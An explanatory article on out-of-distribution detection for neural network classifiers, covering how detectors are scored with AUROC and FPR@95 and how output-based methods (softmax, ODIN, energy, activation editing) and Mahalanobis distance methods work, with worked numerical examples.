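# Out-of-distribution detection in deep neural networks and its theoretical limits

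## What the detectors are asked to do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on it assigns every picture to one of those ten classes, even a picture of an apple, because it has no class for "something else".

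Neural networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. On average, the network assigned a probability of 91% to the digit it picked. A detector is meant to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the network's answer, so that a self-driving car, for instance, can hand control back to its driver.

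Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). The distinction is not always clear, as with the blurred dog discussed below.

### From a picture to a score

The layers of a classifier turn the pixels into successive vectors of activations. Researchers call these vectors features, and usually mean the one just before the final layer. The final layer combines the features into one raw number per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities:

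p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Three classes with logits of 5, 2 and 1 have exponentials of about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Logits of −1, −4 and −5 give the same probabilities, since only the differences between logits matter. An input with a low logit for every class can therefore still get a probability of 93.6% for one of them. The probabilities of the three classes always add up to one, so none is left for the possibility that the input belongs to none of them.

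A detector gives each input x a single number, the OOD score S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. In the notation of *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, the detector flags x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it as ID otherwise. In the examples below, a high score means the input is foreign, though many papers reverse the score so that high means familiar. A post-hoc detector works on a trained network without retraining it.

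Some detectors compute a score from the classifier's outputs (its logits or softmax probabilities), assuming that the classifier is less confident on out-of-distribution inputs. Others use the classifier's features, and usually measure how far an input's feature vector is from those of the training data. A third group of methods trains a generative model, which assigns each input a likelihood (a probability density), and treats a low likelihood as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution.

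### What counts as foreign

Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows, which introduces labels that were absent from the training set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane, for which neither label is correct. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks that doesn't affect the correct label. It changes p(x), the distribution of inputs, but keeps p(y|x), the distribution of labels given an input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

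Real image collections tend to differ from one another in both content and appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) points to a common test that uses photographs of places as the out-of-distribution images for networks trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are mostly single objects. The place photographs differ in both ways, so a good result doesn't show which difference the detector picked up.

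A dog classifier trained only on sharp photographs may well recognize a blurred dog, but papers disagree on whether a detector should flag the image. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID because a human annotator would never mark it as unknown and flagging it would throw away a usable answer. Their "full-spectrum" test puts corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures on the ID side, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same in its full-spectrum experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead treats ImageNet-C (corruptions) and ImageNet-R (changes of style), which also appear in Zhang and colleagues' test, as OOD data that a detector should catch. A detector that flagged every blurred dog would therefore score well under the sparse-autoencoder paper's rule and badly under Zhang and colleagues'.

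Which inputs count as OOD depends on what the classifier is for. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest that OOD inputs are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For most image classifiers that means inputs from new classes, but for a medical classifier it may mean any input that departs from the training data, since a hospital may prefer no answer to a doubtful one. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, accordingly treat a skin photograph with ink marks as OOD, even though the lesion is still either malignant or benign.

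Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they wrote one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability mass lies in regions where the training distribution has none. By this definition, a blurred photograph of a dog is OOD if no training photograph was blurred. Yet they classify it as ID because its label is on the list of training classes, so in practice the label decides. Anthony and colleagues don't use a fixed boundary, arguing that drawing one in advance would presuppose a perfect detector. That seems right for covariate shift. For semantic shift, the list of classes does supply a boundary, but someone has to check the test data against it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, removed 1,203 pictures from one supposedly OOD collection because they overlapped with CIFAR classes.

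In most benchmarks, then, OOD data means images of classes the classifier was never taught.

### Neighbouring tasks

Anomaly detection defines a single notion of "normal" and flags inputs that depart from it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog detector", which should flag a steak or a cat but doesn't need to distinguish French hotdogs from American ones. OOD detection is usually added to a classifier that must still sort ID inputs into classes. Li and colleagues add that an anomaly can be a rare sample from the training distribution itself, with no distribution shift involved.

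Open-set recognition is much closer to OOD detection. In a typical test, a network is trained on six of the ten handwritten digits, then must classify those six correctly and reject the other four. Yang and colleagues regard this as the same problem as OOD detection with different testing conventions. Researchers in open-set recognition split one dataset by class, whereas those in OOD detection take the unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish the two, reserving open-set recognition for new classes within the same domain. The testing conventions matter more than the names, since splitting one dataset keeps covariate shift small and using another often introduces a lot of it.

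Detecting the classifier's own mistakes is a different job, and people confuse it with OOD detection easily because the same scores serve for both. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. If it labels an ordinary ape "bear", it has failed on an ID input. If it receives an ape of a breed missing from its training data, it may answer correctly on an input that is arguably foreign. An OOD benchmark rewards the detector for accepting the mislabelled ordinary ape. Jaeger and colleagues object that most papers in the field promise to prevent silent failures and then measure something else. The objection has bite. On the other side, the set of failures changes with every classifier, so two detectors that alter the network face different tests, while the OOD label stays put. (Jaeger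 and colleagues know this, and propose a measure that scores classifier and detector together.)

### Near and far

Near-OOD data closely resembles the training data, and far-OOD data plainly differs from it. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens and colleagues (2020) note that CIFAR-10 has classes similar to a leopard (cat and dog) but none similar to an oak tree or an orange, so a leopard is near-OOD and the other two are far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues classify whole datasets this way. For CIFAR-10, they count datasets of other single objects as near-OOD and datasets of digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD.

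The terms near-OOD and far-OOD are used loosely. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD data as having only semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having obvious covariate shift. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not rank out-of-distribution datasets by semantic similarity, so they grouped them by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD data is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction. Visual similarity does not always predict difficulty either. Anthony and colleagues found that many detectors catch red ink on skin photographs more easily than black ink, even though the red is close in colour to the lesion.

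### AUROC and FPR@95

To test a detector, researchers score a set of ID images and a set of OOD images and compare the two sets of numbers. Suppose there are five of each:

- ID scores: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70
- OOD scores: 0.35, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90

Here, a higher score means an input is more likely to be OOD, so AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. With five inputs of each kind, it is the fraction of the 25 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the OOD input scores higher.

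| OOD score | ID scores below it | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.65 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.80 | all five | 5 |
| 0.90 | all five | 5 |

The total is 21 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 84%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the fraction from the pair count, with ties counted as half.

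AUROC needs no threshold, but a detector in use does. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and reports the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Five ID scores cannot be cut at exactly 95%, so the threshold has to be above all five, for example at 0.75. The detector then accepts the OOD inputs at 0.35, 0.60 and 0.65, and FPR@95 is 60%. It accepts two of the three only because the threshold has to be above the one ID image at 0.70. If the threshold were 0.45, the detector would reject that image and accept only one OOD input.

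A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many out-of-distribution images at a given threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, on a CIFAR-10 network, using photographs of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data. ODIN had an AUROC of 89.9%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, it also accepted 50.9% of the house numbers.

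AUROC also ignores how far apart the scores are. Squeezing the ten scores above into the range from 0.50 to 0.51 without changing their order would leave the AUROC at 84%, but a tiny error in the threshold would then ruin the detector's decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show this with simulated detectors that have the same AUROC but differ widely in how far apart their ID and OOD scores lie. Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are, although the proportion of alarms that are false does.

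Papers differ on whether "positive" means ID or OOD, which changes what FPR@95 measures. Liang and colleagues (2017), who introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call ID inputs positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive. Applied literally, their convention makes FPR@95 the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy example, catching all five OOD inputs takes a threshold of 0.35, which also flags the ID images at 0.40 and 0.70. The resulting FPR@95 is 40%, compared with 60% under the ODIN convention.

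Tajwar and colleagues (2021) note in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs are the positive class, and recent papers still do. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs positive but still sets its threshold at 95% of the ID data, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) calls ID inputs positive. The choice does not affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the order of every pair unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show.

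From here on, FPR@95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, regardless of which class a paper calls positive. Lower is better. A practical advantage of this version is that its threshold depends only on ID data, which anyone who deploys a classifier can collect. The other version needs a sample of OOD data to set the threshold, and the threshold changes with each new set of OOD images.

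## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest detector reuses a number that every softmax classifier already computes, the probability of the class it picks. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score still means a more foreign input, the score is

S(x) = −max_k p_k

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability as a score. It can work even when the probabilities are far too high, because detection depends only on whether in-distribution inputs tend to score higher than out-of-distribution ones. For example, their digit classifier was overconfident about random noise, but it gave most real digits an even higher probability, so the AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 90%.

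Hendrycks and Gimpel ran similar tests on images, text and speech. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes, and a classifier of film reviews reached 95% against product reviews. A speech recogniser reached at least 98% against recordings with added background noise, but they had to leave the logit for its "blank" symbol out of the softmax, because the recogniser outputs that symbol most of the time with high confidence.

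The results were worse when the foreign data was similar to the training data. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics had an AUROC of 75% against five other topics. The weakest result was an AUROC of 61%, for a network trained to label the parts of speech of words in Wall Street Journal articles and tested on words from blogs. Its average top probability on the blog words was 93%.

The method is appealing partly because it needs no retraining, out-of-distribution data or tuning. Hendrycks and Gimpel presented it as a baseline, assembled test tasks from public datasets, and asked later researchers to compare their detectors with it. On some tasks they outperformed it themselves by adding a network module trained to recognise distorted inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that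 is not trivial to surpass.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common kind of classifier becomes more confident, rather than less, as inputs move away from anything it was trained on. Their theorem covers networks that apply the ReLU function, max(0, t), between ordinary fully connected, convolutional or residual layers.

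A ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, the logits z are a linear function of the network's input x plus a constant, z = Vx + a. The units' on-off patterns therefore divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

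Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray. The ray cannot leave a region and come back to it later, since by convexity the stretch in between would have to lie in that region too. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate:

z_k = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

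Here v_k is row k of the matrix V, and the inner product ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the slope for class k. The class with the largest slope eventually leads, and its lead over every other class grows linearly with α. Suppose the slopes are 3, 2 and 1 and the constants are zero. The top probability is then 66.5% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10, and it tends to 100% as α grows.

The proof fails if two classes tie for the largest slope. When all the rows of V differ, ties occur only for a negligible set of directions. If some rows were identical, the proof would fail for more directions, but Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output were constant.

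Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training points. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, and the softmax gives every class about the same probability. The false confidence therefore comes from logits that keep growing apart, not from the softmax itself.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real images, because their pixel values have a fixed range and can't grow to infinity. Hein and colleagues checked how much this matters by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images. But when they moved the pixel values back into the allowed range, the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence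 was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

### ODIN

ODIN, the detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, also uses the maximum softmax probability, but computes it in a roundabout way:

1. Run the image through the network and divide every logit by a temperature T, often 1,000, before applying the softmax.
2. Compute how the logarithm of the top probability changes with each pixel, and shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it.
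3. Run the altered image through the network and take the top probability at the same temperature as the score.

The class label still comes from the original image, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change.

Dividing all the logits by the same high temperature doesn't change their order, but it can help by making the top probability less sensitive to a single close rival. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 1 for truck, and a foreign photograph has logits of 10, 5 and 5. In both, the top logit leads the others by 5 on average. The ordinary softmax gives the dog a top probability of only 73%, because most of the rest goes to cat, and gives the foreign image 99%, which is the wrong way round for a detector. At T = 1,000, both images have a top probability of 33.44%.

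When the temperature T is large, the score depends on U₁ − U₂/(2T), where U₁ is the average lead of the top logit over the others and U₂ is the average squared lead. ID images tend to have a larger U₁, which helps the detector. But among images with the same U₁, ID images also tend to have a larger U₂, which lowers their scores, probably because some training classes resemble each other and others don't. A high temperature makes the U₂ term negligible, and in the ODIN experiments raising T much beyond 100 made little further difference.

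The change to the pixels helps because ID images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same starting score. A small step of size ε raises the logarithm of the top probability by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so the scores of ID images tend to rise more. If ε is too large, this approximation fails and detection gets worse.

With a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With a Wide ResNet, another convolutional network, it reduced FPR@95 on the same images only from 38.9% to 23.4%. ODIN barely helped when the out-of-distribution images came from the same dataset as the training data. With a DenseNet trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and tested on the other 20, it reduced FPR@95 from 84.1% to 81.1%.

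These numbers also depend on tuning. The experimenters held out 1,000 images from each foreign dataset and chose the T and ε that gave the lowest FPR@95 on them. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this produces a separate ε for every foreign dataset in the benchmark. Someone deploying a detector has no sample of the foreign inputs it will receive. The ODIN experiments suggest that the choice of foreign dataset matters little, but tuning still requires some foreign images.

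### Maximum logit and the energy score

Like every softmax probability, ODIN's score depends only on the differences between logits. Two other scores use the level of the logits as well.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, simply took the largest logit and reversed its sign:

S(x) = −max_k z_k

Using the largest logit as the score addresses a problem with classifiers that have hundreds of classes, many of them alike. If a photograph could show either of two similar breeds of dog, the softmax splits the probability between them, so the top probability is low even though the image is familiar. The largest logit can stay high. It also works for networks that may assign several labels to one picture, where the class probabilities don't have to sum to one. Applying a softmax to the outputs of such a network lowered AUROC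 by 19.6 points.

Replacing the maximum probability with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% for a classifier trained on ImageNet, and from 76.0% to 85.8% for one trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROCs of the two scores differed by no more than 0.2 points. About half of the Places365 improvement came from one test set of computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types missing from the training data, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

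Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits:

E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The energy score, named after a term from physics, is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. High energy is treated as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. For example, suppose one input has logits (10, 7, 7) and another has (4, 1, 1). The largest logit exceeds the others by 3 in both cases, so both inputs have a top probability of about 0.91. Their energies are about −10.1 and −4.1, so the energy score ranks the second input as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

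A short identity shows what happens to the level of the logits in the softmax:

log(max_k p_k) = E(x) + max_k z_k

ID inputs tend to have a low energy and a high maximum logit. Adding the two gives the log of the top softmax probability, but it cancels most of the difference between ID and OOD inputs that a detector could use. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image (ID) and a photograph of a house number (OOD) had top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

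Energy and maximum logit are close relatives. With K classes, −E(x) is never below the largest logit and never more than log K above it, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. They differ most when several classes have nearly equal top logits. Logits of (10, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0) have the same maximum, but the energies are −11.1 and −10.0, so the energy score treats the three-way tie as slightly more familiar. The softmax gives the tie a top probability of only 33%. (Whether a tie should count as a sign of foreignness at all is a separate problem.)

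Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the training data, because training pushes the energy of training examples down. Foreign inputs would then have higher energy, and so lower logits. This argument seems weaker than they suggest. The training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding 100 to every logit would change the energy but not the loss. Ordinary training also does nothing specific to raise the energy of inputs the network never sees. Foreign inputs may well have higher energy, but one has to test this.

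In Liu and colleagues' own tests, on a CIFAR-10 network and six out-of-distribution datasets, replacing the maximum probability with the energy score reduced the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. This was slightly better than ODIN's 35.7%, and the energy score requires neither gradients nor tuning. Raising the temperature made the energy score worse, so they left T at 1. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from the curvature of the energy function instead of its value.

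The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. AUROC fell on two of the six datasets, from 88.5% to 85.2% for pictures of textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% for house numbers. FPR@95 still improved on both, because energy separated the images better near the 95% threshold but put more pairs in the wrong order elsewhere.

The extra information is misleading when a foreign input happens to produce large logits or a familiar one produces small ones. Suppose a familiar image has logits of (6, 0, 0) and a foreign image has (9, 6, 6). Their top probabilities are 99.5% and 91%, so the familiar image correctly gets the higher score. Their energies are −6.0 and −9.1, and because lower energy is taken to mean a more familiar input, the energy score ranks the two images in the wrong order.

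The same thing can happen along the rays in Hein and colleagues' proof. If the largest slope is positive, the largest logit grows and energy falls, both without limit, so the input looks more familiar the further it gets from the data. If every slope is negative, all the logits fall and energy rises, so an energy detector would catch an input to which the softmax assigns nearly 100% confidence. Hein and colleagues' conclusion that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs is therefore a little too strong. But the slopes are unlikely to all be negative in a classifier with many classes, so energy probably offers little protection here.

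### Editing the activations

The network computes the logits from the previous layer's features as z = Wa + b, where a is the vector of features (or activations) and W and b are fixed weights. Several detectors change a before this step and then use the energy score as usual.

ReAct puts a ceiling on the activations. Any activation above a threshold c becomes c, and c is a high percentile of the activations on training data. The idea is that foreign inputs often set off a few units abnormally strongly, which inflates the logits. ASH instead looks at each input separately and sets all activations below that input's own p-th percentile to zero. In the version called ASH-P nothing else changes, and in ASH-B the surviving activations all get the same value. ASH-S multiplies the survivors by exp(r), with

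r = Q / Q_p

where Q is the sum of all the activations and Q_p is the sum of those above the percentile. SCALE uses the same factor but multiplies every activation by it and removes none.

Suppose a familiar image has five activations of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a foreign image has 9, 7, 2, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 20. If the predicted class gives every activation a weight of 0.5, both images have a logit of 10, and a detector cannot tell them apart. The methods would change that logit as follows, with a ReAct ceiling of 6 and a percentile that keeps the top two activations:

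| Method | Familiar image | Foreign image |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| ReAct | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| ASH-P | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| ASH-S | 33.9 | 27.9 |
| SCALE | 61.6 | 34.9 |

ReAct widens the gap by clipping the foreign image's two high activations. SCALE widens it because the familiar image's total is spread more evenly. The familiar image's top two activations make up 11 of the 20, so r is 1.82 and the factor is 6.2. The foreign image's top two make up 16 of the 20, so its factor is only 3.5. Pruning alone makes detection worse here because it removes more from the familiar image.

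All of this depends on the foreign image having more concentrated activations than the familiar one. If the reverse were true, SCALE would do harm and pruning would help. The theory behind SCALE assumes that activations follow a bell curve with the negative part set to zero, and that their ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID data than for foreign data. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that the second assumption fails in three of the four main test set-ups of the OpenOOD benchmark.

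ReAct's assumption doesn't always hold either. In the same paper, foreign inputs had stronger top activations than ID inputs in an ImageNet network, as ReAct requires, but weaker ones in a CIFAR-10 network. Consistent with this, ReAct raised the energy score's AUROC from 84.0% to 87.2% on ImageNet but lowered it from 90.0% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10.

The same method can improve detection in one paper and worsen it in another. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding SCALE to the energy score of a CIFAR-10 network lowered FPR@95 from 35.5% to 21.1%. In the *Ranked Activation Shift* experiments, the same change raised it from 48.2% to 71.8%. Both groups used a ResNet-18, but their OOD datasets differed, and only the second group's average included near-OOD images. It is unclear how much of the discrepancy this explains.

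Hassan and colleagues also propose their own factor. They compute it just before the network averages each feature's small grid of values, using the grid's spread or maximum as well as its average. Combined with ReAct, this factor reduced FPR@95 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 30.8% to about 17%. It was only marginally better than SCALE at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

### Networks with negative activations

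Changing the architecture can hurt a detector's performance more than changing the dataset. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) write in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that many detectors tend to perform worse on other architectures.

For ASH-S and SCALE, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* traces the problem to the factor r. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the top activations can't add up to more than the total, and r is at least 1. Many newer networks don't apply a ReLU at that point. Of ten top-scoring ImageNet models the paper lists, only two have no negative activations.

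When some activations are negative, SCALE's factor no longer measures how concentrated the activations are. With activations of 5, 4, −3, −3 and −2, the total is 1 and the top two add up to 9, so the ratio r is 0.11 and SCALE multiplies the activations by only 1.12. If each negative value were lower by 1, the total would be −2 and the factor 0.80, so SCALE would shrink the activations it is supposed to enlarge.

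The paper tested the methods on ImageNet with four architectures. ResNet-50 applies a ReLU before the final layer. The convolutional networks EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 allow negative activations there. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
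| Energy, no editing | 84.0 | 76.8 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| ReAct | 87.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| ASH-P | 85.4 | 63.2 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| ASH-S | 89.7 | 56.2 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 90.4 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 86.6 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

SCALE is the best method on ResNet-50, but on EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B/16 it does worse than leaving the activations unchanged, even though the experimenters tuned its percentile on out-of-distribution data. ReAct helps on all four networks, presumably because capping high values works the same way whether or not other values are negative.

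The ratio cannot be the whole explanation. ASH-P doesn't use it, yet its AUROC on ConvNeXt-B is 16.9%, far worse than guessing. SCALE does use the ratio and performs better on ConvNeXt-B than no editing. One likely reason for ASH-P's poor result is that it sets negative activations to zero along with the small positive ones, and in these networks a strongly negative activation may carry as much information as a strongly positive one.

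The paper's method, Ranked Activation Shift, avoids both the ratio and the pruning. For many ID images, it sorts each image's activations from largest to smallest, then averages them across images at each rank. It replaces each activation of a new image with the average for its rank, so the largest activation becomes the average largest. This preserves the order of the image's activations but discards their signs and sizes.

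The method has no threshold to tune, and it has the highest AUROC in the table on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50, where SCALE's factor works as intended, the method is almost four points worse than SCALE. Moving only the activations that are too high improved detection in most tests, and so did moving only those that are too low. This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind ReAct that abnormally high activations are the problem. According to the paper, the gain came mainly from a narrower spread of energies among both ID and OOD images, and much less from shifts in their averages.

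## Scores computed from distances between features

Distance-based detectors compare an input's features directly with those of the training data, so they can detect differences that don't affect the classifier's logits. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the final layer maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in many ways without changing any logit. An out-of-distribution photograph can therefore get ordinary logits even though its features are unlike those of any training image. Distance-based detectors rely on such inputs having features far from the training features. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the classifier only has to learn features that distinguish the training classes.

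### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of feature vectors. Their detector needs the trained network and its labelled training data:

1. Average the feature vectors of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, from the differences.
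3. For a new input with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean.
4. Take the smallest distance as the OOD score.

S(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse covariance scales each departure from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. For example, suppose a class has two uncorrelated features, with a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/4 = 2.25. The point (0, 1.5) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.5²/0.25 = 9, because the class varies little in that direction.

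If the features were Gaussian, 95% of the class would have a squared distance below 5.99. A threshold there would accept (3, 0) and flag (0, 1.5). In practice, practitioners set the threshold using the scores of ID images. With a second class that had the same covariance and a mean of (0, 2), the same threshold would accept (0, 1.5), because its squared distance from that mean is only 1.

The detector is compact. For ImageNet and 2,048 features, the means and the inverse covariance matrix come to about 6 million numbers.

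Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to the softmax. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax over linear logits. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. It is also the term that grows fastest as z moves away from the data, which is why a distance can catch inputs that the softmax misses. But many other feature distributions lead to the same softmax, so a working classifier doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also found that picking the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the softmax. This is evidence that the means are well placed, but it is little evidence about the outer parts of the class distributions, where a detector has to draw its boundary.

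The method also has two refinements. The first changes the pixel values slightly to reduce the distance to the nearest class, much as ODIN changes them to raise the top probability. The second computes a distance at several layers and adds the distances with learned weights. The table gives results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the out-of-distribution data.

| Detector | FPR@95 |
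|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with shifted pixels | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% |

The plain distance performed much worse than ODIN, so the refinements account for most of the success. They also needed out-of-distribution images for tuning. Tuned instead on adversarial images (in-distribution images altered to fool the classifier), the full method still beat ODIN but performed less well. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR@95 on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

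### Relative Mahalanobis

The squared distance is a sum over the principal axes of Σ, where each term is the squared offset along an axis divided by the variance along that axis. For a familiar input, each term averages about 1, so with a thousand axes the total is about 1,000, and it varies by several dozen from image to image. A near-OOD input may differ from the training data along only a few axes, and its extra distance is then hard to distinguish from this variation.

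Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) reproduced the problem with simulated data in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Each input had 1,024 independent features with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first feature, the two training classes had means of −1 and 1, and the out-of-distribution inputs had means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features had the same distribution in all inputs. The first feature adds about (2/0.25)² = 64 to an out-of-distribution input's squared distance, but the total contribution of the other features has a standard deviation of about 45. The AUROC was only 83%, even though the first feature alone separates out-of-distribution inputs from training inputs.

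Their remedy is to subtract the distance d_0 to one Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring the classes:

S(x) = min_c d_c(z) − d_0(z)

When a feature has the same distribution in every class, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are nearly the same, so their terms cancel. In the first feature, the overall Gaussian is much wider than the class Gaussians because it covers both classes, so its term subtracts only about 9 from the foreign input's 64. In the simulation, the AUROC rose to 100%.

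The relative distance requires one additional mean and one additional covariance matrix, and it has no hyperparameters to tune. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, slightly above the softmax baseline's 80.1%. For a network that identifies bacteria from short stretches of DNA, it raised AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%. During that network's training, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66% to 53% while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

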